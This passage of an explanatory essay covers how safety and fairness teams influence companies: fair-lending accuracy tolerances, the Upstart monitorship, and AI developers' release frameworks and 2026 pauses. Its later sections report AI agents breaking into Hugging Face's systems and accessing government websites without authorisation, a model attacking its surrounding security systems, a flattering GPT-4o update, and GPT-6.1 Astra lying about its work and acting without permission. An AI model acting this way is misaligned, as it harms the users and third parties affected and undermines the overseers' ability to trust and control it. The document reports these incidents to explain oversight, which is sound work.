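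These estimates are rough because, with 371 people in each group, a simple comparison could reliably detect only changes of at least about a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers also compared users with their own earlier behaviour, which made the estimates more precise. Cunningham found an earlier version of the results odd because it implied that hiding 7% of Facebook content cut total consumption by 20%. The participants were mostly heavy desktop users, and six weeks may be too short to show a recovery like the one at Facebook. But the result fits a survey experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, in which people who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. They also seemed to want more money to read a hateful post than a neutral one, which suggests that people can engage more with content they like less.

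If a measure pays for itself within a few weeks, the safety team doesn't need a budget for it, because an ordinary launch test will show the gain. If the gain takes a year or two, the team needs something like a loan, which a loss budget with refunds can provide. If the measure never pays for itself, a company that cares only about profit won't adopt it, however well its effects are measured, unless somebody has the authority to accept a permanent loss through a budget or a harm limit.

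Companies often can't tell beforehand which of these will happen. Misinformation, for example, might drive users away because it is false, or keep them because it flatters their political views. Existing experiments may not help much, because companies tend to stop tests when the first results look bad and so never learn whether the losses would have faded. A loss budget would let a safety team keep some of these tests running long enough to find out.

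## How do lenders decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness?

US lenders have had fairness teams for much longer than technology companies have, because federal law has prohibited discrimination in lending for about 50 years. A credit model often loses accuracy when it approves applicants of different races at more similar rates, and these teams mostly argue about that loss. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how lenders deal with it. Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair-lending laws described a dedicated fair-lending team. But the business side decided how much accuracy to give up, and was often willing to give up very little.

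### What the law asks of lenders

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers mortgages, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers every kind of credit. Both prohibit disparate treatment, which means treating applicants differently because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. A lender that used race, or a close stand-in for it, as an input to its credit model would be doing this.

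Regulators long applied both laws to disparate impact as well, which is when a neutral-looking practice hurts one group more than another without a good enough reason. Suppose a lender rejects anyone who has moved house in the past year, and this excludes far more Black applicants than white ones. The lender would have to show that the rule meets a legitimate business need, such as predicting defaults. Even then, the rule could be illegal if that need could "reasonably be achieved as well" in a less harmful way. This wording comes from Regulation B, which implements the 1974 Act. The government rewrote the regulation in 2026.

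The wording doesn't specify how much accuracy a lender has to give up, because "as well" could mean exactly as accurate or nearly so. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), neither regulators nor courts had set a concrete threshold. Some courts have asked for an "equally effective" alternative, but one court explained that this means "equivalent, comparable, or commensurate, rather than identical".

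### How a lender tests a model

The lender first rates a new model's fair-lending risk. Models that decide who gets a loan, or at what interest rate, get the fullest review, and those that affect customers less get a lighter one.

Reviewers then go through the model's variables. A former regulator told Black and colleagues that lenders often keep green, yellow and red lists. Green variables have a clear and defensible link to creditworthiness, yellow ones need more analysis, and the lender bans red ones. Reviewers also calculate whether any variable correlates so closely with race or sex that it could act as a substitute for either. This step is meant to prevent disparate treatment.

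For the riskiest models, the team also tests for disparate impact. A common measure is the adverse impact ratio, one group's approval rate divided by another's. If a lender approves 42% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.70. Under a rule of thumb from employment law, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign, and some lenders use 0.90 instead. Outside mortgage lending, lenders generally don't know their applicants' race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses.

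The ratio doesn't show whether the model is equally good at recognising reliable borrowers in each group. In *Modernizing Fair Lending*, Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024) argue that the traditional focus on equal approval rates and prices has neglected such differences. Some lenders use a more lenient test. One lawyer's employer compares a model's predictions with each group's past default rates, and considers the model low-risk if it doesn't make the historical gap worse. If one group defaulted more often because earlier lenders had charged it more, a model could reproduce the resulting gap and still be considered low-risk.

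If the gap is too large, the team looks for a less discriminatory algorithm, a model that performs about as well but has a smaller gap. Most interviewees described a "drop-one" search, in which the team removes one variable, retrains the model, and repeats this for each of the others. Several thought this no longer worked for complex models, where the remaining variables often carry much of the same information. A few lenders instead train thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one that loses no more than 1% or 2% of performance.

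### What a tolerance of 1% or 2% means

Many lenders measure a model's accuracy with the AUC, or "area under the curve". This is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Take a lender whose current model has an AUC of 0.800 and an adverse impact ratio of 0.70. Its fair-lending team finds three alternatives, and the lender would approve 60% of white applicants under any of them:

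| Model | AUC | Loss of AUC | Adverse impact ratio | Approvals per 1,000 Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.800 | – | 0.70 | 420 |
| A | 0.798 | 0.3% | 0.74 | 444 |
| B | 0.793 | 0.9% | 0.81 | 486 |
| C | 0.785 | 1.9% | 0.88 | 528 |

A lender that demands equal accuracy can't adopt any of the three models. With a 1% tolerance, a lender can accept any AUC of at least 0.792, so it chooses Model B. A 2% tolerance lowers the minimum to 0.784, which allows Model C. Moving from no tolerance to 2% gives loans to another 108 of every 1,000 Black applicants.

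The result also depends on how the lender measures the loss. Guessing already scores 0.5, so the current model adds 0.300 and Model B adds 0.293. As a share of that improvement over guessing, Model B loses 2.3% and fails even the 2% tolerance, so only Model A passes. The interviewees' employers used several measures, including AUC, plain accuracy, forecasts of dollars lost and KS (Kolmogorov-Smirnov), which measures how well a model separates people who default from people who repay. Two lenders with a "1% tolerance" might therefore choose quite different models.

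### Who sets the tolerance

Black and colleagues found that lenders nearly always decide case by case how much accuracy to give up. Staff who manage model risk want to keep performance high, while the fair-lending team would accept a small loss in performance for a meaningfully smaller disparity, and the two sides have to "hash it out". One vendor called this question "the source of half of my misery in life" and often heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. A former regulator had seen several companies that allowed no loss in performance.

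Even if the team finds an alternative within the tolerance, an executive can refuse it. "Fair lending is a legal advisor", one engineer explained, and the business can keep the original model if it accepts the legal risk. Fair-lending teams therefore usually have a required review but no veto.

A lawyer who worked in a fair-lending department defended this, saying, "I don't think we have to make unprofitable decisions." The law gives this view some support, since even the disparate impact test lets lenders pursue legitimate business needs. But a less profitable model isn't necessarily unprofitable. If the current model earns $100 million a year and Model B would earn $99 million, the lender would still make a large profit with Model B. A lender that treats any drop in profit as unprofitable will adopt a fairer model only if it earns at least as much as the current one.

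When a lender keeps a model with a large gap, the team often prepares a memo for regulators that lists the tests, any alternatives it found, and the reasons for rejecting them. Some lenders justify the gap with projected lost profits or argue that their model is standard in the industry. An engineer who had also worked as a regulator said many institutions wanted "a credible performance" of searching for a fairer model.

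Several interviewees wished that regulators would name an acceptable loss of accuracy. That would end some of the arguments, but the lack of guidance also helped a few teams. One engineer's employer tried a modern method for reducing bias that worked much better than drop-one, and it might not have tried that method if regulators had published a list of approved ones.

### Why do lenders accept larger losses from drift?

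Credit models get worse as the economy and the mix of applicants change, a process modellers call drift. Lenders usually let a model's performance fall somewhat before they retrain it. One interviewee asked why a lender that accepts a drop of 2.5% or 5% from drift can't accept the same drop to reduce disparate impact. In the example, a 5% drop would take the current model's AUC from 0.800 to 0.760, so Model C, at 0.785, would be well within that limit.

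Lenders have a partial answer to this. They tolerate drift because retraining costs money, but that doesn't commit them to accepting a further loss from Model B, which would be less accurate from its first day and then drift as well. After a 5% drop, Model B's AUC would be about 0.753.

Still, the drift threshold shows how much performance a lender will lose before it fixes a model. If a lender won't spend $500,000 on retraining to recover 5% of its model's performance, it can't easily argue that a 0.9% loss would seriously hurt the business. Relman Colfax describes lenders that use the same threshold for drift and for fairness. For example, if they accept a 5% drop in KS before rebuilding a model, they also accept a drop of up to 5% for a fairer alternative.

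### The barrier between modellers and testers

Many lenders don't let the first-line staff who build a model test it for fairness. A separate second-line team does the testing, and often only that team can see data on race and sex. Lenders fear that modellers with this data might put it into the model, which could be disparate treatment. The separation also keeps the people who want to launch a model from judging its fairness.

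However, the barrier makes problems slow to fix. One engineer told Black and colleagues that modellers weren't allowed to see the results of a failed test, so "they would just be told to change the model" without knowing how. If they had to guess at a fix and wait two weeks for each new test, ten attempts would take about five months. Another engineer wanted to consider fairness while building models, but waited a very long time before the second line would talk to them, and left partly for that reason.

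Some lenders are trying to relax the barrier. One gives modellers an automated tool that estimates bias without showing them anyone's race. The lender limits how often they can use it, because with enough uses they could infer the demographic information. At other lenders, one team builds the most accurate model it can and only then tests it for disparities. This makes repairs faster, but the testers may be less independent if they report to a manager who wants the model to launch.

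The same legal worry affects how lenders search for alternatives. Many academic methods use demographic data while training a model, and lenders often avoid them because they fear this would be disparate treatment. Black and colleagues think this fear is mistaken, but a lender that shares it may be left with drop-one. The team may then report that no fairer model exists when its search was too weak to find one.

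### The dispute over Upstart's model

Upstart runs an online platform for loans funded by banks and investors. Its model predicts whether borrowers will default or repay early, using some unusual data, including where applicants went to college. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, warned that using this data could make loans more expensive for people who had attended historically Black colleges. Upstart disputed the findings, but in December it reached an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model.

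The monitor found that the adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, so it searched for less discriminatory models. The two it examined most closely were Model 2 and Model 4, which it compared with Upstart's existing model:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Change in number of loans accepted by applicants | +3.7% | +10.5% |
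| Change in banks' and investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models raised the ratio for Black applicants, and Model 4 brought every group the monitor tested to at least 0.90. Upstart receives a fee for each loan, so either model would have directly increased its income. The banks and investors would have borne the expected losses. Upstart argued that its business depends on their money and that they are highly sensitive to the accuracy of its predictions.

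The profit estimates have a serious weakness, because they assume the existing model's predictions are exactly right. One test suggested that this model and both alternatives overestimated defaults. Upstart also has no repayment records for the people it rejected, so nobody knows how many would have repaid.

The monitor set the acceptable amount of extra error by looking at how much the existing model's own performance varied. The standard error of that model's average was 10 points, so the monitor would accept an alternative whose average error was at most 10 points higher. This allowed Model 2 but not Model 4. The monitor reasoned that Upstart was already willing to use a model whose performance could vary that much.

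Upstart instead compared models on the same samples of loans and measured the difference directly. The two methods can disagree. Suppose the existing model's errors on five samples are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and an alternative's error is 5 points higher on each. The existing model's average is 500, with a standard error of about 7. The alternative's average of 505 is within the monitor's range, but Upstart's method would reject the alternative because it did worse on every sample.

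Upstart's method is better for finding out which model is more accurate, because when a difficult sample hurts both models equally, the variation between samples doesn't show which is better. The monitor's range also depends on how much testing a company does. Upstart used at least 15 samples for its own comparisons, which would shrink the range from 10 points to about 5. The company would then have a stricter tolerance, even though a given loss of accuracy would cost it the same as before.

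But a real difference can be too small to matter. With enough data, Upstart's method could reject a fairer model because of a tiny but consistent loss in accuracy. The monitor also tested an alternative that was 8.9 points worse than the baseline on loans from the period it was trained on, but only 0.4 points worse on later loans, where it beat the baseline on two of five samples. This suggests that small losses in testing may largely disappear in use. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the monitor had used some of the later loans to choose which variables to remove.

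Another test checked whether a fairer model would lead to more loans for people who can't repay. Model 2 predicted defaults as well as the existing model did, so its extra error probably came mostly from predicting early repayment. Early repayment costs investors money but doesn't harm borrowers. Model 4 missed more of the people who would default.

A tolerance for lost profit would have addressed the disagreement more directly. For example, Upstart and its partners could have agreed to accept a fall in expected profit of up to 4%, which would have allowed Model 2, or up to 2%, which would have ruled it out. They would still have had to agree on the number and on how to estimate profits, but everyone could have seen how much expected profit they were giving up.

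Upstart updated its model before the monitor had finished, so the monitor recommended its method for future versions instead of a particular model. According to the monitor's final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart adopted nearly all of the recommendations but refused this one. It agreed to search for fairer models whenever a ratio fell below 0.90, but because of the cost, it planned to use its newest search method to reduce disparate impact only when a ratio fell below 0.80. The monitor hadn't checked how well that method worked.

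The monitor warned that a company will rarely adopt a fairer model if it insists that the model be as accurate as its current one, and that its testing could become "window-dressing". The company has already tuned its current model to score as well as possible on the chosen measure, so most alternatives will score slightly worse. Upstart said its own approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor didn't verify this. Although the monitor had access to Upstart's data and could publish its findings, Upstart still decided how much accuracy to give up.

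### What the 2026 rule means for fair-lending teams

Fair-lending teams owe much of their influence to government examiners. Financial regulators can inspect a lender routinely, even if they don't suspect discrimination, whereas the federal employment regulator mostly waits for workers to complain. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that "we go through fair lending exams all the time". That lawyer's institution searched for fairer models and documented the results more to avoid an unpleasant exam than a lawsuit. Another lawyer described a team that used news of settlements at other companies to argue for higher standards at its own.

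Until recently, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, supported these teams. Its *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* describes reviews in which examiners assessed whether lenders had searched for less discriminatory alternatives. But the CFPB had never made such a search a formal written requirement. In June 2024, the Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on Obligation to Search for and Implement Less Discriminatory Algorithms* urged the agency to put in writing what its staff had said only orally.

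An agency can easily drop an expectation like this. Under the Trump administration, the CFPB announced in a memo that it would no longer assess bias based solely on statistical evidence. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on 21 July, then removed disparate impact from Regulation B and stated that the 1974 Act doesn't prohibit it. The agency had already told Congress that it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead (Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026)). It received about 64,500 comments on the rule, most of them opposed, but adopted it as proposed (Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*).

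The change matters most for credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some business loans, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). Mortgage lenders can still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article from the consumer law group NCLC, points out that several states, including California and New York, have strong laws of their own.

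There is no good measure yet of how much leverage fair-lending teams have lost, but interviews that Black and colleagues conducted before the rule suggest that the loss could be large outside mortgages. Suppose a team wants its bank to use Model B for credit cards. In 2024, it could warn an executive that examiners might ask why the bank had rejected a fairer model. Now it has to rely on state law and the risk of private lawsuits, and interviewees said lawsuits motivated their employers much less than exams did. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review."

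One lawyer told Black and colleagues that a company could increase its legal risk by testing when the law doesn't require it. A lender that chooses a model because it approves more Black applicants might also worry about disparate treatment claims. The CFPB's final rule moves the risk from statistical outcomes to how lenders make and document their decisions, according to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Final Rule Reshapes Fair Lending Enforcement Under ECOA* (2026). Lenders still have a strong reason to review variables, because intentionally using a proxy for race to disadvantage people remains illegal.

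The new rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which are another way of reducing disparities. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for them. Upstart proposed such a programme during the monitorship, which would have offered lower rates to traditionally disadvantaged applicants, but the monitor and the two advocacy groups decided not to collaborate on it.

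Courts may still overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in Washington, with Relman Colfax among its lawyers. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group filed a second lawsuit on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs in the second case, argues that the CFPB has misread the 1974 Act. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently found that the Act covers disparate impact. But Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, considers it unclear whether courts will accept the agency's new reading.

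A lender that expects the rule to end has a reason to keep running its tests. If it stops, the team may have to rely more on personal appeals, which some teams already made when they still had examiners' backing. One lawyer described asking colleagues, "would you really want your grandmother to know that we were doing this?"

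## What can safety bodies at AI developers stop?

Fair-lending teams can usually make a bank review a model but can't block it. The companies that build the most capable AI models have more detailed rules for deciding whether to release one, because they worry about much larger harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. These safety frameworks set out which dangerous abilities a company tests for, what safeguards a model with those abilities needs, and who approves its release. Safety staff usually test the model and make a recommendation, and senior executives decide. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models or training for safety reasons in the second half of 2026, which provides some evidence of how these arrangements work when stopping is expensive.

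### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It aims to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as killing or seriously injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of risk. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development as well.

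| Step | Who is responsible | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | OpenAI's staff, sometimes with outside experts | They measure the model's dangerous abilities and write a Capabilities Report |
| Safeguards | OpenAI's staff | They describe the planned protections, and the evidence that these work, in a Safeguards Report |
| Recommendation | The Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company | It recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards |
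| Decision | The chief executive or someone he designates | He accepts or rejects the recommendation |
| Oversight | The board and its Safety and Security Committee | The committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it |
| Publication | OpenAI | It publishes test results, its reasons for the release and, for models above the High threshold, its safeguards |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the releases covered by the company's Preparedness Framework, but it can't delay them. The chief executive or his designee appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can make decisions without the group. OpenAI says the group can't "filibuster". It therefore has slightly less power than a team whose review is required.

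The board is a stronger check. OpenAI (2025) describes the Safety and Security Committee, announced in May 2024, as overseeing major model releases. Under conditions agreed with state attorneys general in 2025, the committee can also halt a release. But directors can only reverse a decision they know about. OpenAI has to record the advisory group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation, which could show them whether the chief executive had released a model against the group's advice. The public might not find out, because the recommendation isn't on the list of things OpenAI promises to publish.

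At OpenAI, the people who want to launch a model have to show that it is safe until the decision reaches the chief executive. When the company has been unable to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it has treated the model as if it had, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document on how the company complies with Californian and European law. The advisory group can recommend release if it is confident in the safeguards. The chief executive then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

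In the newer document, OpenAI also promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, which is something like a harm limit. The document covers smaller disasters too, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. OpenAI still judges what is acceptable, but it has to show the board's committee any material changes to the document and publish them within 30 days. Safety staff would therefore have a public rule to cite and would notice if executives weakened it.

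All of this depends on the people who run the tests. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's rules have given one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, more formal power. OpenAI acknowledges that its two reports parallel Anthropic's, so the early steps of a release are similar. But under the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic adopted in October 2024, the officer and the chief executive made the final decision together. Before releasing a model that might have reached a new level of danger, they had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose directors.

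If two people must agree on a decision, either can block it. However, Anthropic gave the role of Responsible Scaling Officer to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He knows the models well, but he also helps lead the work of building them, so he isn't an independent check on that work.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed the best-known promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a 2023 commitment to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safeguards. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now publishes safety goals and regular risk reports, and would consider delaying development if it was ahead of other developers and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

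Kaplan told Time magazine that stopping training at Anthropic while competitors carried on wouldn't help anyone. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. The change also weakens the position of safety staff. In 2024, staff who wanted a pause could point to a rule that required one, but now they would have to persuade the leadership that the risk was high enough and that Anthropic was far enough ahead.

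Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, lists "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, an argument that the planned safeguards make the risk acceptable. Google makes the model generally available only after a governance body approves that case. The bodies it has named include DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council.

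On paper, the framework lets the councils veto a release, but it doesn't explain how they reach a decision or whether Google's leaders can overrule them, so it's hard to tell how strong the veto is. If a model poses a serious risk to the public that Google hasn't dealt with, DeepMind aims to inform governments, which is a weaker promise than publishing the finding.

Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI division, then called xAI, published shorter frameworks in 2025. At Meta, a group of senior decision-makers approves releases, and the company stops development if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe that safeguards can't prevent. At Microsoft, the executives in charge of AI governance or their delegates decide, and the company promises to pause if it finds a risk it can't reduce enough.

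xAI set numerical limits. Its models were supposed to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about dangerous subjects, and to lie in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. Numbers like these are easier to enforce than a promise to reduce risk "enough", but they also have to be strict. A model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

### What if a rival ships first?

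Several of these frameworks let a company relax its rules in response to what competitors do. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. Before doing so, it must judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

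Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar clause. If the company had used it, it would have acknowledged the overall level of risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them too. The word "uniquely" in Meta's policy has much the same effect, because a model doesn't uniquely enable an attack if people can already carry it out with a competitor's model.

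The companies argue that one developer's restraint achieves little once a dangerous ability is widely available. Customers and attackers would use another developer's model, and the more careful company would lose money and influence. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks his company can do more to move others towards better practices when it leads the field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls this a "Race to the Top", but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

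Critics distrust this reasoning because it could keep risk high even after a rival restores its safeguards. Suppose a rival releases a model with almost no safeguards, and the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack rises from 1% to 10%. If OpenAI then weakens its own safeguards to slightly above the rival's level, the chance might rise only to 10.5%, because most attackers already have what they need. OpenAI could argue that half a percentage point isn't a meaningful increase. But if the rival later restores its safeguards, the risk will stay near 10% because attackers can switch to OpenAI's model. Each company can then cite the other's weak safeguards as a reason not to strengthen its own first.

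OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards stricter than its rival's prevents two companies with the same requirement from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other. But one careless company could still lead all the others to lower theirs to just above its own level.

In OpenAI's ordinary reviews, the advisory group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce this publicly, so a rival's release could influence a recommendation without OpenAI invoking the special clause.

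The alternative is for companies to slow down together. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX and the chair of Google DeepMind endorsed slower development on 12 September 2026. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies.

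### A launch that testers had doubts about

In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But its scores on standard tests looked good, and users in A/B tests seemed to like it, so OpenAI launched the update on 25 April. The new version flattered users excessively and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

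OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision. Like the advisers at Facebook, the testers had a hunch about harm to set against measured gains. The *Preparedness Framework* gave them little help because it covers weapons, cyberattacks and the acceleration of AI research, not flattery. OpenAI said that in future it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B tests looked good.

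### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

Two events led OpenAI to pause some of its training in the summer of 2026. In one of them, in July, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model responsible. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

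The other event concerned Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the break-in. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at the Critical level can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without human help.

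According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), right after the break-in the company paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet. It also paused, for two weeks, reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this type of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer.

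However, OpenAI stopped only the work on Astra that failed to meet its new security requirements. Under its framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Whether it followed this rule depends on whether the requirements it was writing that month count as those safeguards. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August it was still planning to do so.

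It isn't clear who made these decisions. OpenAI's statements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September attribute them to the company as a whole and don't mention the Safety Advisory Group. Under the framework, the chief executive had the final say.

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no total. It estimated that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. If a company spends $50 million running those models, monitoring them would cost about another $10 million.

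The monitoring system came with a new power to stop work. When it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, and the chief executive doesn't have to be involved. But the power only covers a particular activity, such as one training run or one task Astra is doing with software tools. A short pause in one of those costs far less than a missed launch.

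OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, rated Astra as Critical, the first of the company's models at that level, but judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. In another test, the predecessor tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task in 56% of cases, and Astra never did.

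These are large improvements, but Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve of the attempts to misuse it. OpenAI had other layers of protection for those cases, and somebody had to judge whether all the protections together were good enough. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating.

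Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced cyber functions and acknowledged that this would prevent some legitimate security work. A safety body can sometimes restrict part of a launch instead of stopping all of it. By holding back only the most dangerous functions, OpenAI could still earn money from the rest.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

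A few weeks later, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, but researchers raised concerns during internal testing. According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, it was more deceptive about what it had or hadn't done, and it more often went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

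Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) calls the decision a delay, but Zeff reports that OpenAI scrapped the release and would instead work on the safety of later, more capable models. The previous week, OpenAI had again paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. It said training would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

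OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update in 2025 despite its testers' doubts, but this time it cancelled a launch over problems with honesty. This was probably partly because the researchers had test results and not just a feeling. The stakes were also higher, because a flattering chatbot can give bad advice, while a deceptive agent with access to other software can do damage itself.

The case is good evidence that safety staff could persuade OpenAI's leaders to give up a launch, but not that they could have stopped one the leaders wanted. The company was under unusual pressure after the Hugging Face break-in. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had publicly agreed two weeks earlier that AI companies should slow down. Berkowitz reports that Altman had also ruled out a stock market listing that year because OpenAI had too much safety work to do. A head of safety systems who raised the same concerns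 just before a listing might have found the leaders much harder to persuade.

Outside experts welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but didn't like how much it depended on the company. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted enforceable rules set by governments. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it strange that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car with unreliable brakes.

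OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced that four organisations, including METR, would work inside the company to evaluate its models and safeguards. These organisations may make it harder for executives to ignore a bad result, but being allowed to evaluate a model doesn't mean they can stop it.

### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

Anthropic announced its own pause on 30 November. It stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause will last until Anthropic has better internal systems for flagging harm, according to WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026).

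Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and its models' security against theft. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei may extend this delay if he isn't satisfied with the progress by January. The separate pause on releases depends on a condition and has no set end date.

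Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). This guarantees safety staff time to look for problems before a flawed model can influence its successors. Some safety teams negotiate similar time-boxes with product teams, but here nobody has to negotiate each one.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that no specific incident caused the delay. Amodei presented Anthropic's measures as voluntary first steps towards laws that he wants the United States to pass. This suggests that the company's leaders chose to slow down and that no threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy forced them to. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause nine months before the delay. Leaders with this much discretion could also become less cautious,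 and Anthropic itself will judge when its systems for flagging harm are good enough.

The cost of the pause is hard to estimate so soon. Anthropic still sells its existing models, so it loses only what the new ones would have earned. It has also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to safety work. Investors didn't seem worried, since Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. A competitor releasing a much better model during the pause would test that claim.

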